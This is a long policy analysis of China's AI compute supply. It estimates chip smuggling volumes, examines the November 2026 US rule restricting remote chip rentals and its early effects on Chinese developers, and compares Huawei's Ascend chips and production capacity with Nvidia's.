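Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up cloud companies abroad, buy large lots from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy.

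The table gives the median estimates in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI converted CNAS's figure by assuming that about a third of the chips were older A100s, while ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that about half the chips came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers from CNAS too. News of a single case, the Supermicro indictment, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

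Reports since April suggest a higher total. According to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*, The Information found that Megaspeed and connected companies may have moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023, worth about $7.5 billion. Epoch AI had allowed for at most 50,000 from Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal gave a larger figure of about $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*.

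These reports don't fully agree. The Information attributes $4.6 billion of imports to Megaspeed over about three years. The Financial Times attributes the same sum to one Malaysian subsidiary in a single year, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Reuters saw records of Megaspeed contracts worth $13.3 billion, but Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* notes that the records don't show that the hardware reached China. Some of it may have stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese companies to rent.

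Epoch AI's total already includes an allowance for undetected smuggling schemes, so adding the chips newly reported by The Information could count some of them twice. But if The Information is right, a single network accounts for more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate, which would make the lower end of its range hard to believe.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. The $11 billion of suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis found for 2026 would buy about 620,000 if all of it was AI servers. In that case, smugglers would have roughly doubled Epoch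 AI's total within a year, which would also make IFP's 920,000 attainable.

### How large a run these chips could support

A $1 billion run lasting 100 days needs about 208,000 H100e, or 7% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted. The smuggled chips alone would be enough for three such runs at once at Epoch AI's median estimate, and for one at the low end of its range. Those who think China can keep pace are therefore right that the number of chips doesn't rule out a Chinese run at this scale.

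Smuggling has also far exceeded the few tens of thousands of chips that Amodei thought the controls would let through. He doubted that anyone could smuggle a million chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is below that, at 466,000. But smugglers could now deliver the computing power of a million H100s with 400,000 B200s.

A $10 billion run would be much harder, because it would take three quarters of the 2.8 million, and the smuggled chips would cover only a third of what the run needs. If smugglers kept up their 2025 pace of 480,000 H100e a year, they would have delivered about 2.1 million by the end of 2028. That would be just enough for one such run, at about the time frontier runs would reach that cost if the trend since Grok 4 continued. But a developer would need every smuggled chip in the country, including some almost five years old.

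The outlook is better for China if other sources grow as fast as IFP expected in October. IFP forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100e in total in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. A $10 billion run would use about a quarter of that total. But the forecast included 2.8 million H100e rented abroad, and the American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. Without them, the run would use about a third of the remaining total.

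### Bringing the chips together

Many restricted chips go to buyers who aren't trying to build frontier models. Epoch AI's list includes an order of 2,400 H100s for an electrical appliance maker. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, to control a container terminal remotely. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) identifies 374 companies in the network that supplies the Chinese military and related buyers.

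Larger projects can also be spread across many sites. Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, according to Quartz. That is more than half the number needed for a $1 billion training run, but an average of about 3,200 per site.

Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have built some of China's best models, have far fewer of their own.

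Mixing different chips in one run causes further problems. In a typical large run, the chips exchange results after each step before starting the next, so the slowest chips and links delay the rest. Nvidia and Huawei chips also need different software. The next table therefore shows how long a $1 billion run would take on one type of chip, or a pair of closely related types, if a single developer had every such chip that ChinaTalk counted. It assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which is generous for the Chinese chips.

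| Chip | Number in China | H100e | Days for a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 93 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 179 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 (legal imports) | 319,000 | 101,000 | 207 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 103 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 42 |

A $10 billion training run would take more than a year even with every Ascend 910C in China. A developer also could not realistically get almost 1.5 million H20s, because companies use them to answer users' requests. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 may outperform an H100 at that task. Smuggled H100s, H200s and B200s are better suited to training, so they probably matter more for frontier models than their share of China's total suggests.

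ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it's unclear how well other engineers could repair one. The more chips a training run uses, the more often one of them fails, so the lack of support is a bigger problem for larger runs.

Since 2022, Beijing has been trying to link computing centres across the country through its National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS compares to an electrical grid. The target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 75,000 H100s at the 4 petaflops per chip that CSIS uses. That is about a third of the chips needed for a $1 billion training run.

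A network of distant centres is also less useful than one large cluster for a single training run, because its chips would spend much of their time waiting for results from other cities. It can still send separate jobs to whichever centre has spare chips. CSIS reports that Chinese developers are already training some models across several data centres, but that doing this at scale would require breakthroughs in asynchronous training, where chips carry on without waiting for one another.

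Beijing could instead order companies to move their chips to one site. CSIS expects it to do so, and notes that a single party commission has overseen science and technology policy since 2023. But if Chan is right that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use, it has a reason to leave chips where factories, hospitals and app users need them.

For a $1 billion run, Beijing would need to pool about 11% of the chips ChinaTalk counted inside China, so an agreement between a few large companies might be enough. For a $10 billion run, even all 1.8 million H100 equivalents would fall short by about 270,000.

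### Whether larger schemes are easier to catch

Large orders attract attention. The appliance maker's order for 2,400 H100s triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to the broker who arranged the deal. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments.

Epoch AI's method may overstate the total if big schemes are easier to detect. Multiplying the Supermicro case by four assumes that schemes nobody has found carried about three times as many chips as that case. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the known volume, which could mean either that investigators mainly find large schemes or that large schemes carry most of the chips.

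But detection often comes too late to limit supply. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2026. By then, a developer could have finished a 100-day training run with those chips and started another.

Detection doesn't always stop the shipments either. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, but more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. At the Supermicro price, that is about 45,000 H100e, though it isn't known how much went on to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees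 worked on trade compliance.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its system for checking where chips are. It will also keep inspecting data centres in person, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026).

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains how the system works. Nvidia gives each data-centre chip a digital certificate during manufacturing. Software on the server collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia. The certificate identifies the chip, and the delay helps locate it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000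 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because either distance or network congestion may have caused it.

In 2025, Nvidia planned to make the location verification feature optional and offer it first on Blackwell chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia was still looking at options for older generations, which include the H100s and H200s that The Information says made up most of the chips in the Megaspeed case. By the November announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

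聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that the customer installs the software and that Nvidia cannot switch a chip off remotely. A smuggler could therefore remove a chip from its server and never run the software again. Nvidia could notice that the chip had stopped reporting, but would not know where it had gone. If Nvidia checked quickly and stopped supplying the customer, it could keep a small diversion from growing to hundreds of thousands of chips.

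## Renting chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. It sends its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, trains its model there and downloads the result. Many Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way until November 2026, though they could not lawfully buy them.

### Why developers rented

Many Chinese companies turned to renting advanced chips after the October 2023 rule stopped their foreign affiliates from ordering them, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Operators built data centres for them nearby, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips.

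Rented chips are also better suited to training than smuggled ones, because the operator can buy thousands of new chips openly, install them in one place and have Nvidia service them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December 2025, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a cloud company in Japan, in a deal worth $1.2 billion. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

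These deals were generally lawful because export controls applied to shipments, and a company that rents computing time receives no chips. BIS had advised that a provider of computing power ships nothing to the user and so falls outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tan suggests that Washington may have tolerated the practice on purpose because it let American officials observe Chinese developers, helped American companies sell chips and cloud services, and gave Washington something to take away later.

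How much computing power China rents is uncertain. ChinaTalk and IFP both put it at about a million H100e, but the INF Tech and Tencent deals total only about 43,000 H100e, counting each chip as 2.5 H100e. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies. Even if all of the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres were as powerful as B200s and served Chinese customers, the three together would make up only a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure. The rest would have to come from other arrangements, such as those of Alibaba and ByteDance, whose size Tan doesn't give.

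A million H100e is still plausible. American cloud companies alone are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, enough to buy about 420,000 H100e at $50,000 each.

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 16 November 2026, during a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. The rule took effect three days later. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

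*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS decides each application case by case rather than banning these sales outright.

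The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip and adds up:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit operations, because it performs them twice as fast but they have half the bit length.

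An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power in data centres that are linked, even if only digitally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore either, because the rule also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Suppliers have to obtain the data centre's checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited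 use.

The limit also covers computing power used on a Chinese company's behalf. A foreign company counts as a restricted customer if it trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that those that don't will "face future export restrictions".

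Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their purpose, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions to BIS every month. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

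The exception doesn't cover the 12-million limit. An American company that rents out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer needs a licence above that limit, just as a Malaysian company does.

The limit exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos to show its users. It can't use the exemption to train a language model, because the definition of a recommender system excludes systems that generate new content.

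The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Tan had warned in May that blocking only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. He thought they had mostly avoided American data centres because the US government can monitor them more easily there.

Some Chinese companies may now accept that risk. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that Chinese companies are exploring ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that such arrangements would be risky and that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find.

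### How tight the limit is

As few as 758 H100s exceed the limit. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.6e24 FLOP, which is about two thirds of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and about a two-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice that capacity a year without a licence.

The table compares the limit with the deals Tan describes and with a $1 billion training run. It assumes INF Tech's chips are as fast as B200s.

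| Cluster | Multiple of the limit | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 1 | 2.6e24 |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 7 | 1.8e25 |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 45 | 1.2e26 |
| A $1 billion run, 208,000 H100s | 274 | 7e26 |

Even INF Tech's cluster, which Tan considers orders of magnitude too small to train a new frontier model, is seven times over the limit.

The limit applies to the capacity available at one time, so a developer could get more compute by keeping a small cluster for longer. But a full year on 757 H100s would give less than 1e25 FLOP. A developer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators and use each cluster for separate experiments. For a single large run, it would have to link the clusters, and BIS would then probably count them together.

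The rule therefore sets a fixed limit, far below frontier scale, on the compute that companies obeying it can rent, unless BIS grants licences freely. Companies willing to hide behind intermediaries can still rent chips, but at greater cost and risk. Tan points out that renters can use anonymous shell companies and spread their work across many clusters, and that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

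If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer that permanently loses a fifth of its compute falls one month further behind. Losing half adds three months, and losing three quarters adds six. Rented chips make up between a fifth and about a third of China's supply in the published estimates, so losing them all would add one to two months to the gap. The effect on frontier models could be larger, because rented chips are often the newest and developers use them for training.

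### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology, but a data centre that rents out computing time provides a service, which creates a legal difficulty. The rule is meant to solve this by regulating the chips used to provide it. If an operator starts using its chips for Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, even though they stay in the same building.

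BIS previously seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, including access to data centres in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

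BIS has a stronger legal position on new shipments than on chips already abroad. Even before the rule, Tan thought BIS could restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip export licences. On chips already abroad, WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the existing prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift. An operator that doesn't need more American chips might risk ignoring the rule, but most will want Nvidia's next generation.

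BIS also claims that much of the earlier renting was unlawful. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the requirement always covered chips in data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. Those claims are also hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice and its support for a new law.

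Nvidia had set a similar limit shortly before the rule appeared. It told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that condition, a large operator could still have rented tens of thousands of chips to a Chinese developer.

### The first two weeks

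Tencent described the rule's effects more clearly than any other company has in public. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedules of the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Lau expected the next model to take longer to train.

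Alibaba was more cautious, saying on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. It also expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year before returning to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). That forecast is about sales of computing services, so it is weak evidence of when Alibaba's next models will be ready. Alibaba had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max model that week.

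The reports about start-ups come from unnamed sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with a quarter of the parameters planned for GLM-5.5.

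Moonshot appears more exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with its operations said the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign capacity, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

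Moonshot would have to lose about three quarters of its effective compute for that alone to cause the six-month delay. A loss that large is possible for a company that depends on rented chips, but the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are in a stronger position because of their reported stockpiles of Nvidia chips. ByteDance may still lose planned capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported that bankers were reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, wanted to buy to serve ByteDance. Companies that build applications on existing models have felt little effect, since few train their own models.

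Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in foreign data centres before Washington acted, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Any contracts they signed may not help them for long, because existing services above the limit also need a licence by February.

Other signs of shortage came before the rule. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, while it was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Their accounts support the broader claim that scarce compute delays Chinese models, but they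 can't be evidence of the new rule's effects.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule an abuse of export controls. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures, without specifying them.

Chinese retaliation could affect how long the rule lasts. When Washington extended its export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. BIS could also still change the rule, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

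### What the releases of 2027 could show

Nobody could have measured an effect on the capability of Chinese models by early December. Training a large model takes months, so the models that Chinese companies released in the two weeks after the rule used computing power they already had. The licence deadline for existing rentals is not until 17 February. A 100-day run that started the next day would end in late May, and the developer would still have to refine and test the model. The first models to show the full effect should therefore appear around the middle of 2027.

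Release dates alone could be misleading. A developer can keep to its schedule by releasing a smaller model, and a late model may be better than the one it planned. The lag between Chinese and American models on the same tests is a more useful measure. American developers may also slow down, which would make the gap look smaller without any improvement in China.

Comparing developers that depend on rented chips with those that own many of theirs would help explain any widening gap with American models. If Moonshot falls further behind while Alibaba and Tencent do not, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. If all three fall further behind by similar amounts, safeguards against distillation become a more plausible explanation, though these may not affect every company equally. DeepSeek offers a third comparison, because it is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips.

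Moonshot's next release, Kimi K4, will be an early test. On the company's usual schedule, it would come out in January 2027, before the licence deadline. If it does and is as strong as expected, Moonshot will have avoided the delay its source predicted, at least for one model. If it comes out in mid-2027, outsiders will need to know whether Moonshot lost its foreign chips or BIS gave its providers licences.

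## Whether Chinese-made chips can fill the gap

If Chinese developers lose their smuggled and rented chips, they will have to rely on chips from Huawei and its smaller domestic rivals. ChinaTalk estimated that these chips made up about a third of China's supply in April 2026. Huawei designs the most powerful of them, the Ascend series. The state-backed Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes the Ascend processors, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is trying to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need.

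### Where production gets stuck

Chipmakers need lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes almost all the advanced ones. Export controls keep its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use an older type. The finest generation of chip SMIC can make at a competitive cost is 7 nanometres. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that SMIC fits 89 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 141 million with its 5-nanometre process and 212 million with its 3-nanometre process.

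SMIC also has less capacity, and a larger share of its chips are defective. The Institute for Progress estimates that, adjusted for quality, factories in the United States and partner countries could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processors as China's in 2025. It cites reports that only 5% to 20% of Ascend processors work, compared with probably 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If 12.5% of Ascend processors and 60% of Blackwell chips work, the advantage grows 4.8-fold, to about 170 or 180 times. That overstates the gap in AI chips, because phone makers also use much of TSMC's capacity.

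Huawei's past output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. By the end of 2024, TSMC had reportedly made 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Huawei's Ascend 910B, in breach of export controls. Huawei had also stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart up to October 2025 contained foreign parts of this kind.

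The newer Ascend 950 is a better test because it uses a new die, so Huawei can't build it from the old stockpile. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. If those are Ascend 950s and Huawei meets the target, that will show that Chinese factories can make AI processors in volume.

Memory has been an even tighter limit. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million processor dies made in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that many dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips.

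HBM is hard to make because each unit is a stack of 8 or 12 memory dies, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT has started producing HBM3, which Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Mint reports that only a fifth of the output is usable. For the next version, HBM3E, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gives yields of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. If all 12 layers have the same independent chance of working, a 20% yield means that 87% of layers work, and a 70% yield means that 97% do. CXMT may therefore be closer to a respectable yield than the stack yields suggest, though raising the per-layer rate by the last few percentage points can take years.

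According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November, no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. That casts doubt on a projection, which the Institute for Progress had cited, that CXMT would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei sells chips with HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. Chinese chipmakers also buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

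The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. HBM also needs its own packaging, with thousands of tiny vertical connections through each stack. CXMT is spending at least $2.5 billion on a plant in Shanghai to package HBM and aims to finish it by the end of 2026.

Huawei, with its background in telecommunications, is less far behind in the links between chips. The Ascend 910C's links carry 784 gigabytes a second, less than half the 1,800 of Nvidia's B300, the best Blackwell chip. Huawei gives a figure of 2,000 for the Ascend 950. For the Ascend 960, it plans to put the parts that convert electrical signals into light directly beside the processors. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that no other company has used this technique in such a system.

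Software has long been a weakness of Chinese-made chips. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and Huawei has had to send engineers to major customers to help them move their code to CANN. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published free tools that make the move easier. One performs matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, and accepts the same commands as DeepSeek's version for Nvidia chips. Another moves data between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*.

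Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that, under some conditions, its new code for Huawei's Ascend chips reached 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical speed in 16-bit matrix multiplication. SemiAnalysis had measured 70% to 75% for Nvidia's H100. But DeepSeek's result is a best case for one operation, and a long training run on thousands of chips also depends on memory, the links between chips, and reliability.

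### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table gives chip speeds in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, because companies often advertise a chip's speed in whichever number format makes it look fastest. The exception is the Ascend 910C, which doesn't support that format. Nvidia's figures are double the 16-bit speeds listed by Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei's come from the roadmap in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The last column gives the number of chips needed for a $1 billion, 100-day training run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. These counts are based on the assumption that Huawei's newer chips, like Nvidia's, are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit.

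| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chips for a $1 billion run in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 208,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 82,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | Not supported (0.75 in 16-bit) | 3.2 | 274,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 412,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 206,000 |
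| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 114,000 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 | 57,000 |

The 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, is half as fast as an H100 and a fifth as fast as a B300. The 960DT would match the H100's speed about five years after the H100's release, although its memory would be faster than the B300's. These are Huawei's own specifications, and those for the 980 are preliminary. Actual performance can be lower. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, although its specified 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's.

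In December 2025 McGuire argued that Huawei was going backwards, because the Ascend 950 would be less powerful than the 910C. The 950 does have lower total processing performance (speed multiplied by the number of bits), so the same 16-bit run needs more 950DTs than 910Cs. But a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek partly did for V3, gets about a third more operations per second from a 950 than from a 910C working in 16 bits.

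Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) adds that a second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter. Nvidia is moving faster. Its VR200 performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second in training, while the 950DT performs 2 quadrillion and the 960DT 4 quadrillion. That makes the VR200 about nine times as fast as the 960DT for developers who can train with 4-bit numbers without losing accuracy.

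### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei also makes far fewer of them, so volume doesn't make up for the lower speed. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei's 2026 output to equal 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, while American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as much. The low figure for Huawei comes from SemiAnalysis, which predicted that manufacturing problems would cut Huawei's output by more than half, and the high figure comes from Bloomberg, which expected output to grow by about two thirds.

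The conversion into B300s favours Nvidia because it equates five Ascend 910Cs with one B300, although 3.3 can match a B300 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the same correction applied to every American chip, the gap would shrink by a third, to a factor of between 29 and 74.

The estimate for Huawei also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. When the Institute for Progress adds them, using an estimate that they contribute half as much as Huawei, the Chinese total is the equivalent of about 167,000 B300s. The American total includes chips for customers worldwide, about a quarter of them outside the United States. Neither total accounts for reliability or software.

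These forecasts date from October 2025, but Huawei's later production plan fits them. By total processing performance, the planned 750,000 Ascend 950s equal 100,000 B300s, near the middle of the forecast range. The plan doesn't include any 910Cs that Huawei made in the same year.

Since an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, those 750,000 chips equal about 380,000 H100s. A single developer with all of them could complete a $1 billion run in 55 days. Completing a $10 billion run in 100 days would require five and a half years of chip production at that rate.

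However, production may grow quickly. In McGuire's most aggressive scenario, Huawei makes four million Ascend 950s in 2027, or about two million H100e. That would almost be enough for a $10 billion run if Beijing gave every chip to one developer. McGuire thinks Huawei is unlikely to make many more chips than this. He expects Nvidia's output to grow even faster, so China could eventually make enough chips for a very large run and still fall further behind.

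IFP appears to have become more optimistic about Chinese chip production. Its October 2026 forecast implies that in 2027 China will have Chinese-designed chips equivalent to roughly three million H100s, far more than it would have if output stayed at the level IFP had projected for 2026.

Huawei hasn't yet assembled its chips in clusters as large as America's biggest. Many of its latest chips are in one of China's largest data centres, in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre run by xAI's parent company, SpaceX. If Colossus 2 has at least as much computing power as Amazon's Indiana site, which has 700,000 H100e, then Horinger has at least 49,000 H100e. In 100 days, a developer could use 49,000 H100e to complete a training run costing about $240 million.

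### Building a cluster from weaker chips

In a large training run, developers divide the model among many chips. Chips that share the work on one layer have to exchange results constantly, so they need the fastest links. Groups of chips working on different data can exchange results less often.

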